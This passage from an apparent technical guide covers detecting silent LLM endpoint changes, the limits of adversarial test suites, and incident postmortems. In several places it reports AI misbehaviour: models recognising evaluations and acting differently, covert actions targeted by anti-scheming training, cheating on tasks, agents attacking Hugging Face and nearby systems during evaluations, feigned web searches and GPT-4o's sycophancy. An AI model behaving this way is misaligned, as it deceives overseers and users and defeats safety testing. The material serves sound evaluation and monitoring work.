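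The method's main limitation is that few endpoints return log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them. A provider could also recognise the letter "x" and always answer it with the old model. And because the method checks only one token, it can't detect a change that affects only later parts of a reply, such as a setting that makes replies shorter.

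### Setting an alarm without knowing the truth

With a 5% false alarm rate, hourly tests of one endpoint would produce about 438 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months, so they needed a much stricter rule for flagging a change. They couldn't check the rule against known changes, because the providers didn't say when they had made any.

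For each hour, they compared one window of 24 responses with the next, using the average difference from step 5. They reported a change only if the result exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. The first condition excludes small changes, since a difference of 1.0 means a typical token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely. The second prevents repeated alarms at endpoints whose values always fluctuate a lot.

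They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints:

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints | Endpoint-years of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0.0 | 19 | 6.9 |
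| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0.0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

The total is probably too low because the rule ignores small changes. The rule would have missed the bank's difference of 0.12. It would also miss a provider that switched to a smaller model for the same two hours every evening, since all 24-hour windows would contain two such hours and look alike.

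The ranking of providers is uncertain too. Detecting no changes at OpenAI is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.43 changes per endpoint-year, just as a test in which no attack succeeds is compatible with a success rate above zero. No provider confirmed a specific change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

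### Prompts with two equally likely answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes B3IT, a method that removes the need for log-probabilities. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output.

At a low temperature, a model almost always picks the token with the highest score. If two tokens are tied, each has a probability of 50%. If one then moves ahead by a gap g, its probability at temperature T becomes

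1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)),

if no other token is in contention. With a gap of 0.05, this is 51% at a temperature of 1 but 99.3% at 0.01. A change too small to notice at an ordinary temperature therefore turns an even split into the same answer nearly every time. Most prompts have a clear winner before and after the change, so they reveal nothing.

To find border inputs, the software sends very short prompts three times each at a temperature of 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. It then sends each border input 50 times to measure how often it normally gets each answer. For each later check, the software sends five border inputs three times each and measures how far the answers have moved from those frequencies.

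Users need more than one border input to detect a change reliably. If the model normally splits evenly between two answers on an input, three responses to it will all agree 25% of the time by chance. With five independent inputs like this, all five will show that agreement by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

B3IT reached a detection score of 0.9 on altered versions of nine models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best alternative that also used only output tokens, a version of model equality testing at temperature 0, scored 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 for $67.

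The researchers also looked for border inputs at 131 commercial endpoints and found them at 78%. In a separate study, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One of these changes is independently documented. According to Together AI's public changelog, the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, newer model on 29 January, so users who kept the old name and didn't read the changelog could have switched models without knowing it.

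After a model changes, its old border inputs may no longer produce ties, so the software may have to find new border inputs before it can detect the next change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this search by using the same ordinary-language prompts for every endpoint, before and after each change.

### Relay services

A relay is a company that passes users' requests on to the providers of many models. It can profit by charging for an expensive model and using a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to three unofficial relays. At one, the replies sold as GPT-5's differed from the official endpoint's on both mathematics and science questions.

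Users of a relay can often compare it with the official endpoint. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, do this with five prompts that ask the model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models choose some options more often than others, and the pattern differs from one model to another. The tester collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from the official endpoint once, then 50 answers from the relay in every audit, and runs a chi-squared test for each prompt.

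The five p-values are combined with the formula

T = average of tan[π(0.5 − p)],

and the overall p-value is 0.5 − arctan(T)/π. A very small p-value makes its term enormous, so one revealing prompt can outweigh four uninformative ones. If the p-values are 0.1%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, the first term is about 318 and none of the others is larger than 1 in size. The overall p-value is 0.5%.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 possible substitutions of one model for another among 16 models. For the four claimed models they examined in more detail, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct with 50 answers per prompt. An audit of these models cost between $0.003 and $0.048. They always replaced one model with a different one, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method detects a compressed version of the same model.

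It also produced many alarms when the relay served the right model but with changed settings. A system prompt that asked for direct answers, lower-case letters or JSON (a structured data format) led to rejection in at least 99% of audits of DeepSeek Flash. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, even minor changes led to rejection in up to 31% of audits. A failed audit is therefore a reason to ask the relay's operator what has changed, but not proof of fraud.

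A relay that uses a substitute might still pass the audit by recognising the five prompts and sending only those to the genuine model. It might also use the substitute for only some of its traffic. In simulations, the method could estimate the substitute's share of traffic to within about six percentage points with 50 answers per prompt, but Miao and colleagues haven't tested this on a real relay.

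### What to do after an alarm

An alarm from any of these methods is evidence that the distribution of the endpoint's outputs has changed. It doesn't identify the cause or show that the replies have got worse. At one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attributed to a superficial change in how the software converts text to tokens.

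The size of the difference is also a poor guide to quality. On programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the distance between two endpoints and the gap in their accuracy (R² = 0.39). In one case, the distance was large although both versions of a Llama model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, with one writing incorrect code and the other writing nonsense.

The bank therefore needs a separate test for each behavior it cares about. A single score could hide a change like GPT-4's between March and June 2023, when it became better at refusing sensitive questions but worse at following formatting instructions. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) recommend a separate set of tests for each kind of risk, each with its own minimum standard. In an exploratory study of several model versions, they found that such tests can reveal declines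 that overall scores miss.

The bank could check the format of the replies first, because this takes minutes and needs no human judgement. If its software expects the single word "loans" and the model starts to write "Topic: loans", every loan conversation may fail even though the model identifies topics as accurately as before. The bank can then repeat its fixed set of 300 attacks and compare the results message by message. Staff also need to label a new sample of conversations to find out whether the error rate has risen.

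These tests are much less sensitive than the alarm. If the error rate is 4% both in 500 labelled conversations from before the change and in 500 from after it, the true rate could still have risen by about 2.4 percentage points, which would mean 240 more wrong answers a day.

The bank also can't postpone a silent change until it finishes testing, because its customers are already using the new model. If the bank finds a serious problem, it can switch to another model, restrict what the assistant does or take it out of service. To switch, it needs a second model that has already passed the same tests.

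## Do adversarial tests represent real use?

An attack suite contains the attacks its designers thought of, in proportions they chose. The share of these attacks that succeed can differ greatly from the share of real attacks that succeed against the deployed system, and it doesn't show how often people attack the system.

Suppose 1% of the bank's 10,000 daily conversations are hostile, and 1% of the hostile ones succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is

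10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 a day.

Doubling either the number of attacks or their success rate doubles the number of successful attacks to two a day. If a new release halves the success rate while the number of attacks doubles, the bank still faces one successful attack a day.

The bank has to measure the hostile share of conversations in production, which is hard. If staff read 500 random conversations and find five hostile ones, the 95% interval for the hostile share runs from 0.3% to 2.3%. Even if the bank knew the attack success rate exactly, the true number of successful attacks could be anywhere from one every three days to more than two a day. Staff may also fail to recognise a skilful attack.

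OpenAI builds some of its safety tests around conversations in which earlier models did badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore warns that the error rates don't represent average production traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), published both kinds of rate for an earlier model, GPT-5.4:

| Type of unsafe reply | Rate on hard prompts | Rate in production, per 100,000 replies |
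|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

The ratio between the two columns varies by category, so no single factor converts one into the other. The rate on hard prompts is about 60 times the production rate for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for violence. For non-violent wrongdoing, failures occurred in production but not on the hard prompts. The production rates are also uncertain because a language model graded the replies. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01% of safe replies, it would add ten false failures per 100,000 replies.

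Results on the hard prompts were also poor predictors of whether a problem would become more or less common. Over three model releases, a problem's rate in production changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the hard-prompt results predicted the direction correctly in seven of them.

Hard tests are still useful because they find failures quickly. At the rates above, finding ten violent replies takes about 60 hard prompts, compared with 73,000 replies in production. OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for failures, but РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports that these searches don't show how often the failures occur in real use either.

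### Attackers adapt while a suite ages

Attackers who adjust their messages to a system's replies usually succeed far more often than a fixed set of messages. A fixed set also becomes less representative as developers repair the weaknesses it covers and attackers move on to others.

Suppose the bank faces 100 attacks a day, all similar to those in its test suite, and 1% succeed. A year later, only 40 of the 100 resemble the attacks in the suite, and 0.1% of those succeed. The other 60 use newer methods that work 3% of the time. The suite now shows a tenfold improvement, even though successful attacks have risen from 1 to about 1.8 a day.

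### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The ability to recognise this is called evaluation awareness. Researchers often measure it by counting the runs in which the model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, meaning misbehaviour that a model hides. Covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% of runs for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Mentions of being in a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. The researchers think this awareness probably caused part of the improvement. Open mentions by o3 are too rare to explain its 12.6-point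 fall in covert actions, but the model may also have recognised tests without saying so. According to an Apollo talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in a separate experimental training run.

The rates in 2026 are much higher. When Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra, the model mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at the high setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. Transformer, a news site, adds that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessors, so the true rate may be higher still. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models rose from almost no evaluation awareness to near American levels within months.

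Anthropic also looks for signs of test awareness in a model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a concrete choice. The rates for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed.

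Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment in which a line was added to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% with the added line, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% to 53%). The results come from one artificial task, and peralice calls them tentative.

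But awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six models respect warnings such as an access restriction. The researchers compared a test with similar cases from real coding sessions. All six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, even though they mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of test runs and only 5% to 23% of real runs.

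The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more. They respected the warning 61% of the time when they guessed correctly, but only 23% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the warning for an attack. The tests were only approximately matched to real cases, and six models are a small sample. Still, the bank can't assume that its tests always make the assistant look safer than it is.

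The bank can check how realistic its tests are by asking a language model to separate test conversations from real ones. When Williams and colleagues did this with GPT-5.2, it correctly identified 99% to 100% of conventional tests and mistook only 5% of real conversations for tests. It relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. This measures what a model can detect when asked, which may be more than it notices during a task. A likely clue in the bank's tests is that Anna's and Ben's accounts have no ordinary payments. Ivanov claims to have built tests that models can't distinguish from production data.

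### Failures too rare for a test

A test of 1,000 conversations will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a million, and an upper bound on the failure rate doesn't show whether such failures exist. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict such rare failures from small tests.

The forecast starts with each message's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one message in n reaches or exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for the messages with the highest elicitation probabilities, −ln Q(n) falls by the same factor whenever n increases tenfold.

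Suppose one message in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The logarithmic values are 9.21 and 6.91, so the factor is 0.75, and the bank can continue the series:

| n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | Forecast |

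The most dangerous of 1,000 messages would probably fail if the bank tried it once. But at 100 hostile messages a day, the bank would receive 100,000 in less than three years, and the most dangerous of those would work about once in 50 attempts.

To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. They tested this method on machine-written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close. These forecasts are rough, since a forecast of 2% could mean anything from 0.2% to 20%, but they are more informative than a test result of zero. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted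 a curve to all the probabilities.

The method assumes that test messages and later messages come from the same source and that attackers don't adapt. Forecasts can also vary a lot between samples because they depend on only ten values. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which required access to the model's token probabilities. Without these, the bank would have to count successes, and at a probability of 0.01% it would need about 100,000 replies to a single message to get ten successes. A smaller experiment did count successes, and in three of four cases the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

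### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tested new models on real conversations. Their method, called deployment simulation, has four steps:

1. Choose conversations at random from recent use of the current model.
2. Keep each one up to a randomly chosen user message and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Grade the replies, and use the failure rate as a forecast for production.

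One study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models and compared forecasts with what happened after release. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while the hard prompts did so in seven. The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did not beat a simple forecast that each of 20 problems would stay as common as before. The researchers had registered in advance the hypothesis that it would. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 problems, but not on average. Many rates had hardly changed, which favoured the simple forecast. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 problems, and the simulation was more accurate for eight of these.

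The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the production software. Without these, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The bank should therefore first replay conversations with its current release, whose real failure rate it already knows, to check whether the staging copy gives the same rate.

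Replayed conversations look much more like real use than conventional tests do. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The results are less reassuring for newer models that use tools. Astra mentioned being in a test in 9.6% of replayed coding tasks with simulated tools, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions. Differences between models may explain part of this gap, since several models had produced the original sessions. OpenAI therefore puts more weight on a direct comparison, in which a judge model mistook the replay for the real session 42.6% of the time, where 50% would indicate a perfect imitation.

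Privacy rules limit which conversations OpenAI can replay. Williams and colleagues used only chats from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and software removed identifying information first. The study excluded temporary chats, business accounts and requests from other companies' software. It also excluded conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. If OpenAI were the bank's provider, its forecasts would leave out the bank's customers because they reach the model through the bank's software.

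The bank would have to replay its own conversations, which requires a legal basis for using them and a way to remove names and account details. If it can't use the originals, it could write artificial messages from structured descriptions, as ProxyDrift does, or use public data. Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for recent private data. However, a general collection of chats would contain few banking questions.

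A replay also tests attacks poorly. Only about 100 of 10,000 replayed conversations would be hostile, and the attacker can't respond to the new model, which writes just one reply. A replay will probably miss very rare failures too, since one million conversations have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million.

### Weighting attacks by current traffic

The bank can keep its attack suite and adjust the result for the attacks it actually receives. Suppose a third of the suite consists of false claims of authority, a third of role play, and a third of requests spread over several messages. The first two kinds work 0.5% of the time and the third 17%, so the suite's average is 6%. If spread-out requests make up only 3% of real attacks, the success rate for current traffic is

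0.97 × 0.5% + 0.03 × 17% ≈ 1.0%.

If their share then rises to 20%, the rate becomes 3.8% and successful attacks rise from about one a day to four, even though neither the assistant nor any result in the nightly test has changed.

The suite should contain many spread-out requests even while they are rare, because the bank needs an accurate success rate for them before they become common. The weights are only as accurate as the bank's classification of real attacks, and they can't account for a kind of attack that is missing from the suite.

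### Choosing new tests

Real failures are a good source of new tests because some arise from interactions that nobody considered before release (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026, *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*). If the assistant reveals a customer's balance, the bank can replace the customer's details with Ben's, write several variants of the attack and add them to the suite.

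OpenAI similarly built a test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The test combines very difficult tasks with a tempting way to cheat by attacking a nearby system. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the test contains only two systems to attack, so it provides little evidence about other situations.

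The bank could hide 100 of its 300 attacks from the team that builds the assistant, to check whether developers have repaired only the exact messages they can see. If the success rate falls from 6% to 1% on the visible messages but stays at 6% on the hidden ones, the repair was too narrow. OpenAI runs a related check on Astra by taking half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking model that it didn't use to produce training data. A hidden set loses its value if developers keep adjusting the system in response to its results, so the bank should use it sparingly and replace it periodically. The bank should also make sure that the provider, which receives every test message, can't train on those messages.

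Drift alarms can show where new tests are needed. Xie suggests that an alarm could trigger an audit or human review. If the alarm comes from a surge in questions about cryptocurrency, for example, staff can read some of the new messages and write adversarial tests about it.

A few attacks a day barely affect a monitor that covers all customer messages, so the bank should run a second monitor on the messages its security filter flags. If the filter catches most attacks, a rise from three to 20 spread-out requests among about 100 flagged conversations will stand out within a day. Attacks that the filter misses never reach this monitor, so staff still need to look for them in a random sample of unflagged messages.

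## What have monitoring and testing caught or missed in practice?

In the best-documented cases, providers saw normal results in their own tests and discovered the fault through user complaints. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) together give dates for seven harmful changes.

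| Change | Began | Fixed or withdrawn | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o becomes too agreeable | 24 April 2025 | 28 April | 4 |
| Some Claude requests go to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Claude puts foreign characters into replies | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude drops the most likely next word | 25 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 10–18 |
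| Claude Code reasons less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code loses its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| A new instruction shortens Claude Code's replies | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The last column covers diagnosis and repair as well as detection. Companies rarely publish reports on faults that tests caught before release, so these cases show how checks fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

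### GPT-4o in April 2025

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had tested the update in four ways: evaluations on fixed datasets, safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users, hands-on trials by experienced staff, and an A/B test of how a small number of users rated and used the model. The dataset evaluations and the A/B test gave good results. Some of the staff said the model felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the good results.

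OpenAI then spent two days watching early usage and user feedback. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the problem by weakening the main training reward, which had limited sycophancy. One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

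The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured user approval too. If training teaches a model to win approval, its ratings will rise whether its answers get better or only more flattering. A bank that trains its assistant on customer ratings therefore needs some other measure of quality, such as quality labels from staff.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over testers' doubts even when A/B results look good.

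### Three faults in Claude in 2025

The first of Anthropic's three faults sent some short requests to servers configured for very long ones. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of them.

The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The third came from a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips. The bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden it, but engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

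Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, and releases changes to a small group first. Users began to complain in early August, but their reports looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation only when the complaints became more frequent and persistent late in the month.

A fault that affects few requests barely changes an average score. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted and every misrouted reply were wrong, the score would fall by only 0.6 percentage points, less than the 1.3 points it typically varies by chance. At that rate, log-probability tracking with one request an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days.

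Some users nevertheless fared much worse than the average suggests, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation tended to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

Anthropic gives other reasons for the delay. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer can still pass a test. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most conversations that users hadn't reported. The three faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms. The compiler bug could also appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on.

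Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and added a test for unexpected characters. The bank could add a similar test at almost no cost by counting replies that contain letters from an alphabet the customer didn't use.

### Claude Code in 2026

The three changes of spring 2026 were all in the software around the model. Anthropic's ordinary model endpoint was unaffected, so tests run against it would not have detected them.

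In March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning because long pauses made the program seem frozen. Its tests had detected slightly less intelligent results, but Anthropic thought the much shorter waits were worth it. It reversed the change after users disagreed.

The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test, and staff use all missed the bug. Few tests leave a session idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

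The third was a line in the system prompt that limited final replies to 100 words unless the task required more, and text between tool calls to 25. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Small drops in success rate take a lot of data to detect. If the rate falls from 80% to 77%, a tester who gives each version different tasks needs about 3,200 tasks per version for a 5% false alarm rate and a 10% chance of missing the drop. Anthropic's result is less likely to be due to chance because the same drop appeared in two models.

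Outsiders can sometimes measure such changes. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's report doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she found. If the bank's assistant is an agent, the bank could similarly track how often the assistant looks up the current loan rules before answering a question about them.

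### Complaints without a single cause

Users can also report a problem that nobody can clearly identify. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated complaints that Codex, its programming agent, had got worse around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025. Neither OpenAI's own use of Codex nor its main product metrics showed a decline.

A dedicated team spent a week proposing causes and testing them one by one. It found that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and removed it. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Performance also fell when Codex repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for more text, which happened in a growing share of sessions.

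None of these explained a steady decline. Tibo attributes the complaints to a combination of smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour. Users had also connected more tools to Codex over time, so changes in the model's inputs may account for part of the apparent decline. The complaints led OpenAI to real faults but were poor evidence of how large the decline was.

### From an alarm to a cause

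Suppose the bank's monitor shows that loans have risen from 20% to 30% of conversations. Staff should first check the data, because a new topic classifier, a missing day of logs or unmarked test traffic could all produce the same alarm. Running the current classifier on the old reference messages takes minutes and can rule out the classifier change as the cause.

The next step is to check whether the system has changed. The bank can send its fixed prompts to the provider's endpoint and compare the replies with old ones. It can also list recent changes to its own prompts, filters and documents. It helps if staff use the same version as customers. The Codex team moved everyone at OpenAI to the public setup and removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on or off. Anthropic's staff had often used different builds of Claude Code from the ones its customers used.

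Staff then need to compare topics, languages, channels and servers to find out which conversations are affected. OpenAI did this in 2026 to explain why its models kept mentioning goblins. According to Gizmodo, users had complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was too familiar, and a safety researcher who kept seeing "goblin" and "gremlin" suggested including those words in the investigation. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched.

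The Deep Feed (2026) reports that OpenAI traced 66.7% of GPT-5.4's mentions of the word to the 2.5% of traffic that used a personality called "Nerdy". Relative to traffic, the word was almost 80 times as common there as elsewhere. This pointed to a training reward for that personality, which gave higher scores to replies with creature metaphors.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* adds that mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 dropped after the company retired the personality in March. They rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had the personality but whose training data contained many references to goblins and gremlins. Retiring the personality hadn't removed everything the models had learned from it.

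Once the bank knows which conversations are affected, it should label a sample of them and a sample of the rest. If the assistant normally gets 12% of loan answers wrong and staff find 40 errors in 100 new loan conversations, the bank has a serious problem. If they find 12, customers may just be asking about loans more often.

The right response depends on the cause. If the fault began with a new release, the bank can go back to the old one before it fully understands what went wrong, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If the loan rules have changed, the old release will give outdated answers too, so the bank should pass loan questions to staff until it has corrected the assistant's documents. Retraining makes sense after a lasting change in customers' questions, but only once the data are sound, or the new model will learn the errors in them.

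### Estimating what a repair would gain

Diagnosis is harder when several things change at once and the correct answers arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (October 2026) proposes recreating current conditions in old data for which the correct answers are known. The method applies to models that use tables of data, such as one a bank might use to predict whether borrowers will repay.

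Suppose self-employed applicants have risen from 20% to 40% of the total. At the same time, a faulty link between two databases has left 40% of applications without an income. On old, labelled applications, the model's accuracy is:

| Applicant | Income present | Income missing |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 92% | 90% |
| Self-employed | 80% | 60% |

Accuracy in the reference period was 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 80% = 89.6%. To recreate today's conditions, the bank deletes the income from a random 40% of the old applications and fills the gaps the way the live system does. It then counts each self-employed applicant twice and each employed applicant three quarters of a time, to match the current mix. The model's accuracy on the altered data is

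0.6 × (0.6 × 92% + 0.4 × 90%) + 0.4 × (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 60%) ≈ 83.5%.

If the bank repairs the link and restores the incomes but keeps the new mix of applicants, accuracy rises by about 3.7 percentage points, to 87.2%. Calculating the gain with the old mix of applicants gives only 2.2 points, so the bank would underestimate the benefit of the repair.

The weights must come from data the fault hasn't affected, such as employment type in this example. Otherwise the method can treat a broken database as a change in customers. The researchers demonstrated this with a model that predicts which users will leave a music streaming service. They measured errors in the estimated F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. When users really had become less active, reweighting the old data gave an error of 0.01. When a simulated database fault set half the users' activity to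 zero, the error was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming nothing had changed.

In the main experiments, recreating both kinds of change generally gave the most accurate estimates. For the streaming service with missing data, this method's estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for ordinary reweighting and 13.5 for assuming no change.

In a 12-week example with five simulated faults, the true outcomes were known only after a delay of 37 days. In week 6, a database link failed for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have helped little. An error in how the system recorded payment methods mattered more. In week 12, replacing out-of-date activity data would have lowered the F1 score. The size of a fault in the data is thus a poor guide to what staff should repair first.

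The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users who left almost doubled. The simulated faults didn't cause the fall, and reweighting couldn't reproduce it from the inputs. The main experiments also assumed that staff had already identified every fault. The bank might adapt the idea to its assistant by rerunning labelled conversations with the outdated documents that a faulty search had returned, but the experiments covered only tabular data.

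### How often do failures go unnoticed?

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) uses the title term for a state in which a system is failing while every measurement in use looks normal. The blindness is incidental if adding a monitor could reveal the failure, and structural if no available signal could. The GPT-4o case was incidental because OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy. For a monitor that tracks only inputs, blindness to concept drift is structural when the drift leaves those inputs unchanged.

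Bajaj collected 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, company reports, academic papers and the press. She classed 19 of them (53%) as silent, meaning that people found them through audits, manual reviews or complaints rather than alerts. A random sample of 36 would give a 95% interval of about 37% to 68%, but these cases were not randomly sampled. Incidents reach a court or newspaper because they caused harm, and a working monitor may prevent that harm, so the collection may underrepresent incidents that monitors caught.

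The classification has problems too. Five of the silent cases are failures of evaluation, which always count as silent under Bajaj's definition. Without them, the silent share is 14 of 31, or 45%. One of her leading examples, the British Post Office's Horizon system, was accounting software rather than AI.

Bajaj labelled the incidents herself. A second expert checked 20 cases and agreed with her on the type of failure in all of them, but didn't check whether the failures were silent. Bajaj also wrote 14 synthetic incidents and cites their similar share of silent failures as support, but invented cases can't confirm a real frequency. In a worked example of a "failure budget", the table gives 50% where her formula gives 5%. The distinction between incidental and structural blindness is useful, but the 53% is not a reliable estimate for deployed systems in general.

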